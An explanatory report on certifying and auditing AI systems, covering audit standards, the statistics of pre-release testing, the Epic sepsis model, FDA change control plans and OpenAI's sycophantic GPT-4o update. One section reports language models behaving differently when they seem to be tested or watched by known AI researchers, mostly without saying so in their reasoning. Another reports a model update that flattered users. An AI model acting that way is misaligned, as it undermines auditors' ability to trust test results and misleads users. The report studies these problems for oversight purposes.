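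By July 2026 the bill no longer proposed certifying models, but it still covered their behaviour after release. It would have created a state commission to write "advanced safety standards" for systems in operation. Auditors would have asked whether a system had "achieved and maintained" an appropriate level of risk and whether it needed continued monitoring. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned of conflicting standards in different states. The final law contains neither the commission nor its standards.

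The disagreement is partly about an empirical question, how well a company's procedures predict the behaviour of its products. Nobody appears to have compared failures at companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to seek certification and may also report more of their failures. Until someone attempts it, a buyer is safer treating the certificate as evidence about the company and asking separately for tests of the system.

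### Whether there are standards to audit against

In October 2024 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a more basic objection to compulsory third-party audits of AI, which its members would have to undergo. "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard," its senior vice president Aaron Cooper told Ng (2024), in *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*. BSA (2024) contrasted AI with finance and cybersecurity, where auditors work under strong standards and oversight, and wanted companies to carry out their own impact assessments instead.

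In 2025 the group told California lawmakers that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards for conducting audits, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to do the work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) replied that many auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had begun to require audits of hiring software. It also cited a KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use.

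This reply was weak because the New York firms show that a legal duty creates a supply of auditors, but not that those auditors have a standard to apply. KPMG sells audits, and the committee's chair authored the bill. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet later called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

The objection also has support from organizations that wouldn't be audited themselves. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government put off accreditation and chose to develop the profession first, with a code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and an £11 million innovation fund. The Center for Democracy and Technology accepts that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

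Anthropic gave a better reply in 2024, in a passage that the Assembly committee quotes. It conceded that nobody knew which standards would work, and argued that the way to find out was to build a trial testing system. UL's quickly written hoverboard standard is a modest precedent, but UL could draw on decades of experience with batteries and chargers, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents.

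The objection is strong against a certificate that declares a model safe, because two certifiers could use different tests and both defend their choice. It is weaker against an audit of whether a developer did what it promised, because the promise sets the requirement. An auditor in Illinois doesn't need a theory of safe AI to see that a promised test never took place. The Business Software Alliance's alternative has the same problem. A company that assesses its own system also needs a standard to measure it against, and outsiders are even less likely to see which one it chose.

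Even compliance audits lack a complete standard. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for gathering evidence and staying independent, but those standards don't settle how many tests a developer can miss and still be in substantial compliance. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether skipping a test on a minor update is a material deviation.

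California's lawmakers have tried to address the complaint about auditors before requiring most developers to be audited. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards later requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, because SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards. However, Illinois's audits start in 2028, so their first reports could appear before California has to open its register.

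## What tests before release can show about behaviour in use

An auditor with an agreed standard still needs evidence that a system meets it. Before release, most of that evidence comes from tests that use a few hundred or a few thousand chosen cases to represent the millions that users will bring.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop tests its refund chatbot in 300 conversations, and the chatbot never pays a refund it shouldn't. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, its chance of having no failures in 300 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. After 300 clean conversations, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

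The same reasoning works for any number n of independent trials without a failure. The upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/n when n is large. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one fails, it needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to the public sets of harmful requests that developers use to test language models. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that responds safely to all of them could still fail once in 174 similar requests. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of passing the whole set. At that rate, a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 harmful answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt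 Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by number of requests, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures.

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. By Kaur's approximation, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

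Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly and found failures in about 5.5% of runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A prompt with that failure rate would pass three runs in a row 84% of the time, so a test that runs each prompt only once or twice can easily miss the problem.

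An AI agent complicates the arithmetic further because it can keep trying. Developers sometimes divide a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing power without permission, into milestones and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones at which the agent fails all ten of its test runs. At 97.5% confidence, the agent could make up to 185 attempts in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress. A certificate based on such tests would have to state whether the agent can keep its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

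### Why testing can't show that failures are extremely rare

Civil aviation commonly requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing could not show that complex software meets this requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini imagined a tester who has run a program for t hours without a failure and has no other reason to trust it. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that the program will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the program must already have run for a billion hours without one. That would take about 114,000 years on one computer, or 114 years on a thousand. The formula depends on how the tester's initial ignorance is represented,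 but Littlewood and Strigini point out that other reasonable choices still leave a gap of several orders of magnitude between the testing that is feasible and the testing needed.

Engineers usually have other reasons to trust a program, such as a development method that has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini considered this too. If the method has succeeded in all ten previous projects, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far higher than one in a billion. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, so failure-free hours before a fix are weaker evidence that the fixed program is reliable.

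Computing is much cheaper than in 1993, and a developer can quickly test a chatbot in 30,000 conversations. But someone has to write realistic conversations and judge the answers. If another AI model does both jobs, the result depends on how well it imitates customers and recognises failures.

Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and so had to add separate safeguards. LungFlag's certificate similarly requires a radiologist to read every image. However, radiologists catch fewer of the program's misses than their overall error rate suggests, because images that are hard for the program are often hard for them too. Radiologists who miss 5% of all collapsed lungs might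 miss 20% of those that LungFlag misses.

### When users bring a different mix of cases

The 3/n limit applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the shop's chatbot fails in 0.01% of ordinary refund requests but in 2% of requests for orders paid partly with a gift card. The second kind makes up 0.5% of test cases but 10% of real requests after Christmas.

| | Failures from ordinary requests, per million | Failures from gift-card requests, per million | Overall failure rate |
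|---|---|---|---|
| Test mix (0.5% gift cards) | about 100 | 100 | about 0.02% |
| Real mix after Christmas (10% gift cards) | 90 | 2,000 | about 0.21% |

The overall failure rate rises tenfold although the chatbot hasn't changed. A larger test with the old mix would only measure the 0.02% failure rate more precisely.

A better report would give the two failure rates separately, so that the shop could work out the overall rate for its own customers. But in a test of 30,000 requests, only 150 would involve gift cards, and the tester would expect about three failures among them, which is too few for a precise estimate. The certifier would do better to test several thousand gift-card requests, far more than their usual share, and then weight the results to correct for this.

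This works only if someone has identified gift cards as a separate group. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use. She compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. Some difference is unsurprising because most real users aren't trying to cause harm, and the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

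Machine-written prompts may widen the gap between tests and actual use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied how people ask whether they are talking to an AI. People's questions were much more varied than a machine-generated set, even among direct questions alone.

Hospitals often lack the separate results they would need for such a calculation. Of the 903 AI devices in Windecker and colleagues' sample, 505 had a reported clinical performance study. Only 145 of those studies gave information by sex and 117 by age, so a hospital with unusually old patients could rarely adjust the published accuracy to fit them. Just over half of the studies, 259, had no stated design. Twelve were randomised trials and 41 were other studies that followed patients forward in time.

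### Statistical certificates

Someone must also decide how many failures are acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to do this before testing starts, by setting a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then have to show, using a prescribed statistical method, that the upper bound on its system's failure rate is no higher than that maximum. Levy and Perl compare the maximum to a speed limit, which reflects a judgement about how many accidents society will tolerate.

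One example is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. The developer takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many altered copies of each, adding glare, lens scratches or electronic noise. For each copy, the developer records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. The developer then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses its tail to estimate how often a small disturbance would turn the right answer into a wrong one. Finally, the developer averages the estimates across images and adds a margin for sampling error.

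The proposal has advantages for a certifier. The test requires no access to the model's internals, and another laboratory can repeat it against the same published threshold. The proposal also prevents the company, which would profit from a lenient threshold, from choosing the acceptable level of risk. If regulators adopted such thresholds, this would partly address the Business Software Alliance's complaint that auditors have no standard to apply.

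The certificate would measure something narrower than "failure rate" suggests, because the method starts from images that the system already gets right. A pedestrian the system misses in clear daylight doesn't count. For LungFlag, the method would estimate how often image noise makes the program miss a collapsed lung it would otherwise have found. The certifier would still need an ordinary accuracy test to learn how many collapsed lungs the program misses even without the noise.

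The braking example also sets a target that the method can't realistically reach. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion operating hours. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/α)/(2t²) images for a margin of t with an error probability of α. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 billion billion images. The developer would also have to convert a probability for each altered image into a rate per hour of driving. Levy and Perl give no test results for the braking system and call for a full trial on a real one.

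Extrapolating from a bell curve reduces the number of tests needed for each image, but the curve must be accurate far out in its tail, where there are few or no observations. Researchers have checked the method against exact calculations on small networks of about 300 neurons, and the results differed by less than 1%. That is good evidence for a claim that the system fails one time in 20, but almost no evidence for a claim that it fails one time in a billion.

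The method suits language models less well. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, although the estimates were still close to the true values where the researchers could check them. Replacing words with others of similar meaning usually gave scores that fit the curve better. Levy and Perl suggest that a developer could narrow or redefine the range of inputs until the scores fit. A certifier should be wary of this, because customers will make typing errors even if the certificate excludes them.

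Levy and Perl explicitly exclude deliberate attacks, fairness and inputs outside the agreed range. They accept that the certified rate no longer holds if conditions move outside that range, as when a car is driven in weather that the test didn't include. They suggest fitting the car with a monitor that detects such conditions and stops it safely. They weight each kind of disturbance that the certificate covers by how often drivers meet it. These weights are estimates, and if they are wrong, the certified figure is wrong for the same reason as the chatbot's 0.02%.

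### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic measured the accuracy of its sepsis model by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, an outside validation at the University of Michigan by Wong and others found 0.63. Of every 1,000 patients in that validation, about 66 developed sepsis. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 22 of them, along with about 160 patients who did not have it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis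 of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports the Michigan figures.

Later validations gave similar results. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and got 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected considerably better performance.

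The gap may have had several causes, one being that the first model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well on old records by repeating what they knew and still give a hospital little useful warning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86. The first version did worse on the same visits, scoring 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement held when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

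A general certificate alone still isn't enough to ensure that the second version of Epic's sepsis model is used safely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. At the 60% level, sites had three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the earliest scores unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

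All four health systems had tuned the second version to their own past patients, so their models were no longer identical. A certifier would have to decide whether to certify Epic's tuning method or each hospital's copy. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Results for Epic's other tools show that a developer's tests aren't always misleading. For its index of patients whose condition is getting worse, Patel and colleagues found a combined AUROC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's sites. The gap was larger for its end-of-life care index, which scored 0.76 in outside studies and 0.89 at Epic's sites. Part of that gap may come from a different mix of patients, because two of the three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and the index scored 0.82 in the third,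 which covered older adults generally.

### Systems that behave differently under test

So far, this section has considered systems that behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Volkswagen, however, programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and to clean their exhaust fully only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

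Further laboratory tests would have kept giving good results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a road test as well, though it initially allowed them to emit about twice the laboratory limit. A road test is harder for a car's software to detect because traffic, hills and weather vary. It is also closer to what regulators care about, so it can identify cars with high emissions on the road even when the manufacturer hasn't cheated.

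The 3/n rule can fail completely for an AI system that recognises tests. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would support little beyond a claim about how the system behaves when it detects a test. The trials would also not be independent, since the same response to being tested could produce all the results.

Language models respond to clues about who is using them. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), a study by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. Seventy belonged to well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. Others were celebrities, invented employees of AI organisations or invented members of the public.

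The average effects were small. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said. It also marked other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Its rate of outright refusals hardly changed. A few names had larger effects, and one lowered Claude's stated confidence by five percentage points. The researchers tried that name on 24 models from several companies. Stated confidence fell in 22, and the fall was statistically significant in 16.

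An auditor can't count on finding such effects by reading the model's written reasoning. In the main tests, Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of the trials examined. Some older models mentioned it much more often.

Zhong and colleagues see no sign that anyone intended this behaviour, whereas Volkswagen's was deliberate. They also measured responses to fixed questions rather than performance in critical work, and early trials on more objective tasks found no clear effect. A 1.4-point shift wouldn't change the result for a model that passed by a wide margin. But an auditor who logs in with a recognisable name or work address may see a slightly more cautious model than customers do, and nobody knows how large the difference would be on long tasks. Auditors could check by repeating some tests under ordinary customers' names.

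In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further and calls for auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but about different risks, because samples of real conversations would show how the shop's chatbot behaves with customers, while a test can present it with a fraud that no customer has tried yet.

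### What testing does well

Tests are good at finding common faults, because frequent failures tend to show up first. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, and the developer can fix it before release. Further testing brings smaller gains. In one project that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers ran a program for almost 12 times as long, but its average time between failures increased less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A single user would probably never encounter such a fault, but if 5,000 copies were in constant use, each fault would cause an error about once a year.

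Kaur defends testing against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. She compares a model that fails in 1% of cases with one that fails half as often. On a test of 520 prompts, the safer model is about 14 times as likely as the riskier one to produce no failures. Even a single failure would point towards the safer model, because the riskier one would normally produce about five. For harms that occur once in 100,000 cases, a test of 520 prompts with no failures provides almost no evidence.

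Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the team could instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model would be only weak evidence that the model is acceptable. A certifier should therefore ask testers to try their methods on a model known to be unsafe and on one believed to be acceptable. It should also count a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because each attempt builds on the last.

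A test before release also provides a baseline for later monitoring. If LungFlag found 92% of collapsed lungs in the certifier's test but only 87% in a hospital's later monitoring, the hospital can run the certifier's original images through its own copy. A result well below 92% would point to a change in the program or its settings. If the copy still scores 92%, the hospital should look for the cause in its patients, its scanners or the way it counts missed cases.

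## When an update ends a certificate's validity

When LungFlag's developer replaces version 4.2 with 4.3, the certifier has to decide whether the test results from 4.2 still support the certificate. Repeating the whole assessment after every update would be safest, but it would discourage the developer from fixing known mistakes. Aviation and medical device regulators each allow some changes without a full reassessment.

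### Minor and major changes to an aircraft

US aviation rules class a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve minor changes under a procedure that the FAA accepts, without first sending the agency its data.

A major change needs the FAA's approval. The company that holds the aircraft's type certificate can ask the FAA to amend it, but any other firm must apply for a supplemental type certificate under the eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). A workshop that wants to mount a satellite antenna on the roof of an A320, for example, must apply for one and show that the altered aircraft still meets the safety rules. The supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's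 approval of the change and the aircraft's existing type certificate, according to the eCFR's *Issue of supplemental type certificates*.

The workshop therefore doesn't have to prove again that the A320's engines are safe. This is possible only because engineers can work out what an antenna affects, such as drag, wiring and the strength of the roof around it, and because Airbus can't redesign the roof of an aircraft already in service without anyone noticing.

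### Approving changes before they exist

The FDA's rules for medical devices started from a similar idea. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require another application. This suits a hip implant better than a program whose accuracy may fall as hospitals buy new scanners. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) argues that slow and expensive re-approval kept obsolete models in use. It cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update with new data.

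In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve device changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining the model or adding a scanner model. It states how often it expects to make them and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device has to keep its intended use.
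2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It keeps the test data apart from the training data and fixes the pass marks beforehand. It compares each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

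If a new version fails a test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and leave that change out. The maker may, however, retest if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. Anyone inspecting the records should examine these retests closely, because a maker that keeps finding reasons to retest could eventually pass by luck.

Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release the listed changes without a new application. If the maker departs from the plan, it will probably need a new application, and selling the altered device without one is generally illegal.

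The comparison with the original device keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. After five updates that each lowered its performance by half a percentage point, LungFlag would be 2.5 points below the original.

### Two updates to LungFlag

Suppose the FDA cleared LungFlag 4.2 with a plan for one kind of change, retraining on new X-rays of adults to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a sealed test set that includes 1,500 collapsed lungs, each confirmed by a CT scan. A new version must raise fewer false alarms than 4.2, and its detection rate may be at most two percentage points lower, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval.

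| | Version 4.2 | Retrained version, good result | Retrained version, poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs that 4.2 missed and this version found | – | 30 | 30 |
| Collapsed lungs that 4.2 found and this version missed | – | 24 | 48 |
| Total found, out of 1,500 | 1,380 (92.0%) | 1,386 (92.4%) | 1,362 (90.8%) |
| Lower end of the interval for the difference | – | −0.6 points | −2.4 points |
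| Decision | – | Release as 4.3 if false alarms fell | Do not release |

The poor version would still meet the 90% threshold in LungFlag's certificate, but the plan stops it because the test can't rule out a loss of more than two percentage points.

Now suppose the developer trains version 4.4 on children's X-rays and finds that it detects 94% of their collapsed lungs. Even with this result, the update is outside the plan. The FDA cleared LungFlag for adults and never reviewed a method for testing it on children, so the developer needs a new application. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a maker retrains a program that checks the position of feeding tubes so that it also detects collapsed lungs. The maker needs a new application even though the new function is just as accurate as the old one.

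A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't test it as agreed. If LungFlag's developer ran short of CT scans and asked radiologists to confirm the collapsed lungs instead, it would have changed the reference standard that the FDA had agreed to. The FDA gives a similar example involving ventilator software.

The developer of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has updated it under a plan of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original, and the developer checked that the new version did no worse than the original within groups of patients.

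Few makers of AI devices have adopted predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 had a plan. They could not identify why the others had none. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the public records mentioned a modification protocol for 83% of the plans. For the remaining plans, about one in six, a hospital could not tell from those records whether a protocol existed.

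The plan also provides only limited outside verification. The FDA reviews the method, but the maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files, and the agency does not intend to review those changes again in later applications. In ISO/IEC's terms, each update gets a first-party assessment under rules that a public authority has approved. A private certifier could go further by holding the sealed images and testing each new version on them. It would have to replace the images from time to time, because a developer that gets a score for every attempt gradually learns what is in the set.

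### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the developer defined at the first assessment and described in the technical file are exempt. LungFlag 4.3 could qualify for similar treatment as a planned change, but version 4.4 could not.

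Under the act, an outside organization such as a hospital or software firm also takes on the developer's legal duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, much as the workshop with the antenna has to apply for its own certificate.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act doesn't specify how much detail a planned change needs. A developer might write "periodic retraining to maintain performance", which would cover almost anything, or set out pass marks as precise as LungFlag's. A notified body can send back a vague plan. But most developers of hiring or credit systems will assess themselves, so the same company will write the exemption and later decide whether a change fits it.

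González and colleagues point out that under both the American and European rules, an update should not make performance worse, but neither set of rules defines what counts as better or worse. Suppose a retrained LungFlag detects 94% of collapsed lungs in men instead of 92%, but only 89% in women. If four out of five patients are men, the overall rate rises to 93%. González and colleagues want developers to decide before approval how they will weigh such results. That would at least stop them from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the scores.

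### Why language models and agents are harder

LungFlag's developer decides when to change its model, but the shop with the refund chatbot doesn't, because it rents its model from another company. Lee and colleagues conclude that a system built on a rented model breaks the assumption behind certifying a fixed configuration. It is as if Airbus could change the shape of an aircraft's roof after the FAA had approved the workshop's antenna for it. The shop can ask for a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

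The shop can also change the chatbot without changing the model, by connecting it to a new tool or by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If a manager adds the line "never let a customer leave unhappy", the chatbot may start paying refunds it used to refuse, even though the model file still has the certified fingerprint.

Responsibility for such changes is hard to assign. Williams and colleagues explain that companies that modify a model may know too little about it to recognise the risks they are adding, while its original developer can't foresee everything thousands of customers will do with it. They expect that rules for the original developers will have to cover some of this risk, for example by limiting what customers can modify. They would add duties for customers only where customers could still raise the risk to an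 unacceptable level.

A change control plan is also harder to write for a chatbot. LungFlag either flags an image or doesn't, so two error rates describe most of its performance. People ask a general chatbot for recipes, legal advice and comfort after a death, and nobody can set a pass mark for every kind of request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update shows how much careful testing can miss. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

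OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and then withdrew a model update. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so flattery was not among their main targets. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

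The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes reward agreement, so the ratings probably increased the flattery further.

A plan like the FDA's probably would not have stopped this update. The FDA wants makers to test changes in combination, but OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before releasing it. It had no test for flattery, and a plan written that spring would most likely have lacked one too. The company did have a written requirement on flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document setting out how its models should behave has "an entire section" on it. An auditor who compared that document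 with the list of tests could have found the gap without running the model.

A rule that relied on OpenAI to announce important changes would also have failed. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it. It later admitted that its release notes lacked detail. It has since promised to explain even subtle updates, to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to test new versions on volunteers first. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If that is right, a certifier can't apply aviation's category of minor changes to a chatbot, at least not on the developer's word.

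The Sunday night repair was itself a hurried change to the system. A certificate that became void whenever someone edited the system prompt would have penalised OpenAI for making its product safer. Certification rules therefore need an exception for emergency repairs, with a review soon afterwards. Restoring a version that the certifier has already examined is simpler, because the earlier findings still apply if nothing else has changed.

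### Certificates that lapse when a condition fails

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "live certification" as a way to put validity conditions into practice. It relies on a current record of the facts behind a certificate. A material change in any of those facts flags or downgrades the certificate until an auditor reviews it. A simpler version gives every certificate a short expiry date. Under both versions, the developer is supposed to warn the auditor of coming changes.

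Brundage and colleagues also want faster-changing things to be checked more often. A company's safety culture, security and procedures for approving releases change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. A training run, a release or an incident should prompt its own review. Settings and the model's behaviour can change on any day, so they need automatic monitoring. A fact that rarely changes may still deserve frequent checks if a mistake about it would be disastrous.

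For the refund chatbot, such a certificate might contain these invented conditions:

| Condition | How often it might change | Check | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two managers can raise the refund limit | Every year or two | Yearly audit | The shop has a month to correct it |
| The chatbot runs on version 7 of the supplier's model | Every few months | Review before each switch | The certificate lapses until the review is complete |
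| The system prompt and tools match the certified copy | Any day | Automatic comparison every hour | The certificate shows "under review" |
| The chatbot pays at most 40 refunds per 1,000 conversations | Any hour | Automatic count | An auditor investigates |

Other fields already do parts of this. Companies with an information security certificate have to keep their controls working between audits, and aviation organisations must have their approvals amended when they no longer meet the original terms. But AI companies make changes far more often. If the shop edits its prompt every week and each review takes ten days, the certificate will always be under review, and customers will learn to ignore the warning. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting for similar reasons.

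An automatic lapse also needs a signal that the certified company doesn't control. The auditor's own software could compare the shop's prompt with the certified copy. It couldn't do the same for the supplier's model, which stays on the supplier's servers. The label "version 7" is little proof that the model hasn't changed. The auditor could instead send the model the same questions every day and watch for changes in its answers. Those answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to decide how big a difference counts as a change.

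### How large a change has to be

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much an update can change an AI system before its certificate stops being valid. Financial auditors have an easier task because they can express most errors in money, and many start from a rule of thumb for which errors matter, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. There is no common unit for comparing changes in a chatbot, such as a slight improvement in arithmetic and a slight increase in flattery.

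One option is to measure the effort behind a change. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take a similar approach, generally treating a company that modifies a model as its new developer if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it would miss the shop's new line in the system prompt, which takes no training.

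Certifiers could also sort changes by type, as is done in aviation, and require a review for every new tool or model but not for spelling corrections. This catches some obvious cases, such as giving a chatbot the power to issue refunds. It works less well for rewording a prompt, where the type of change is a poor predictor of its effect.

That leaves measuring the update's effect, which takes a lot of testing. Suppose the chatbot wrongly pays a refund in 1% of conversations, and the certifier wants to know if an update has raised that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the certifier needs about 7,750 test conversations with each version. If it tracks 40 independent measures this way, an update that changes nothing still has an 87% chance of causing at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for each measure would prevent most of these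 false alarms, but the certifier would then need about 16,000 conversations per version to detect the same rise. Even then, the tests would not detect a change in flattery unless flattery was one of the 40 measures.

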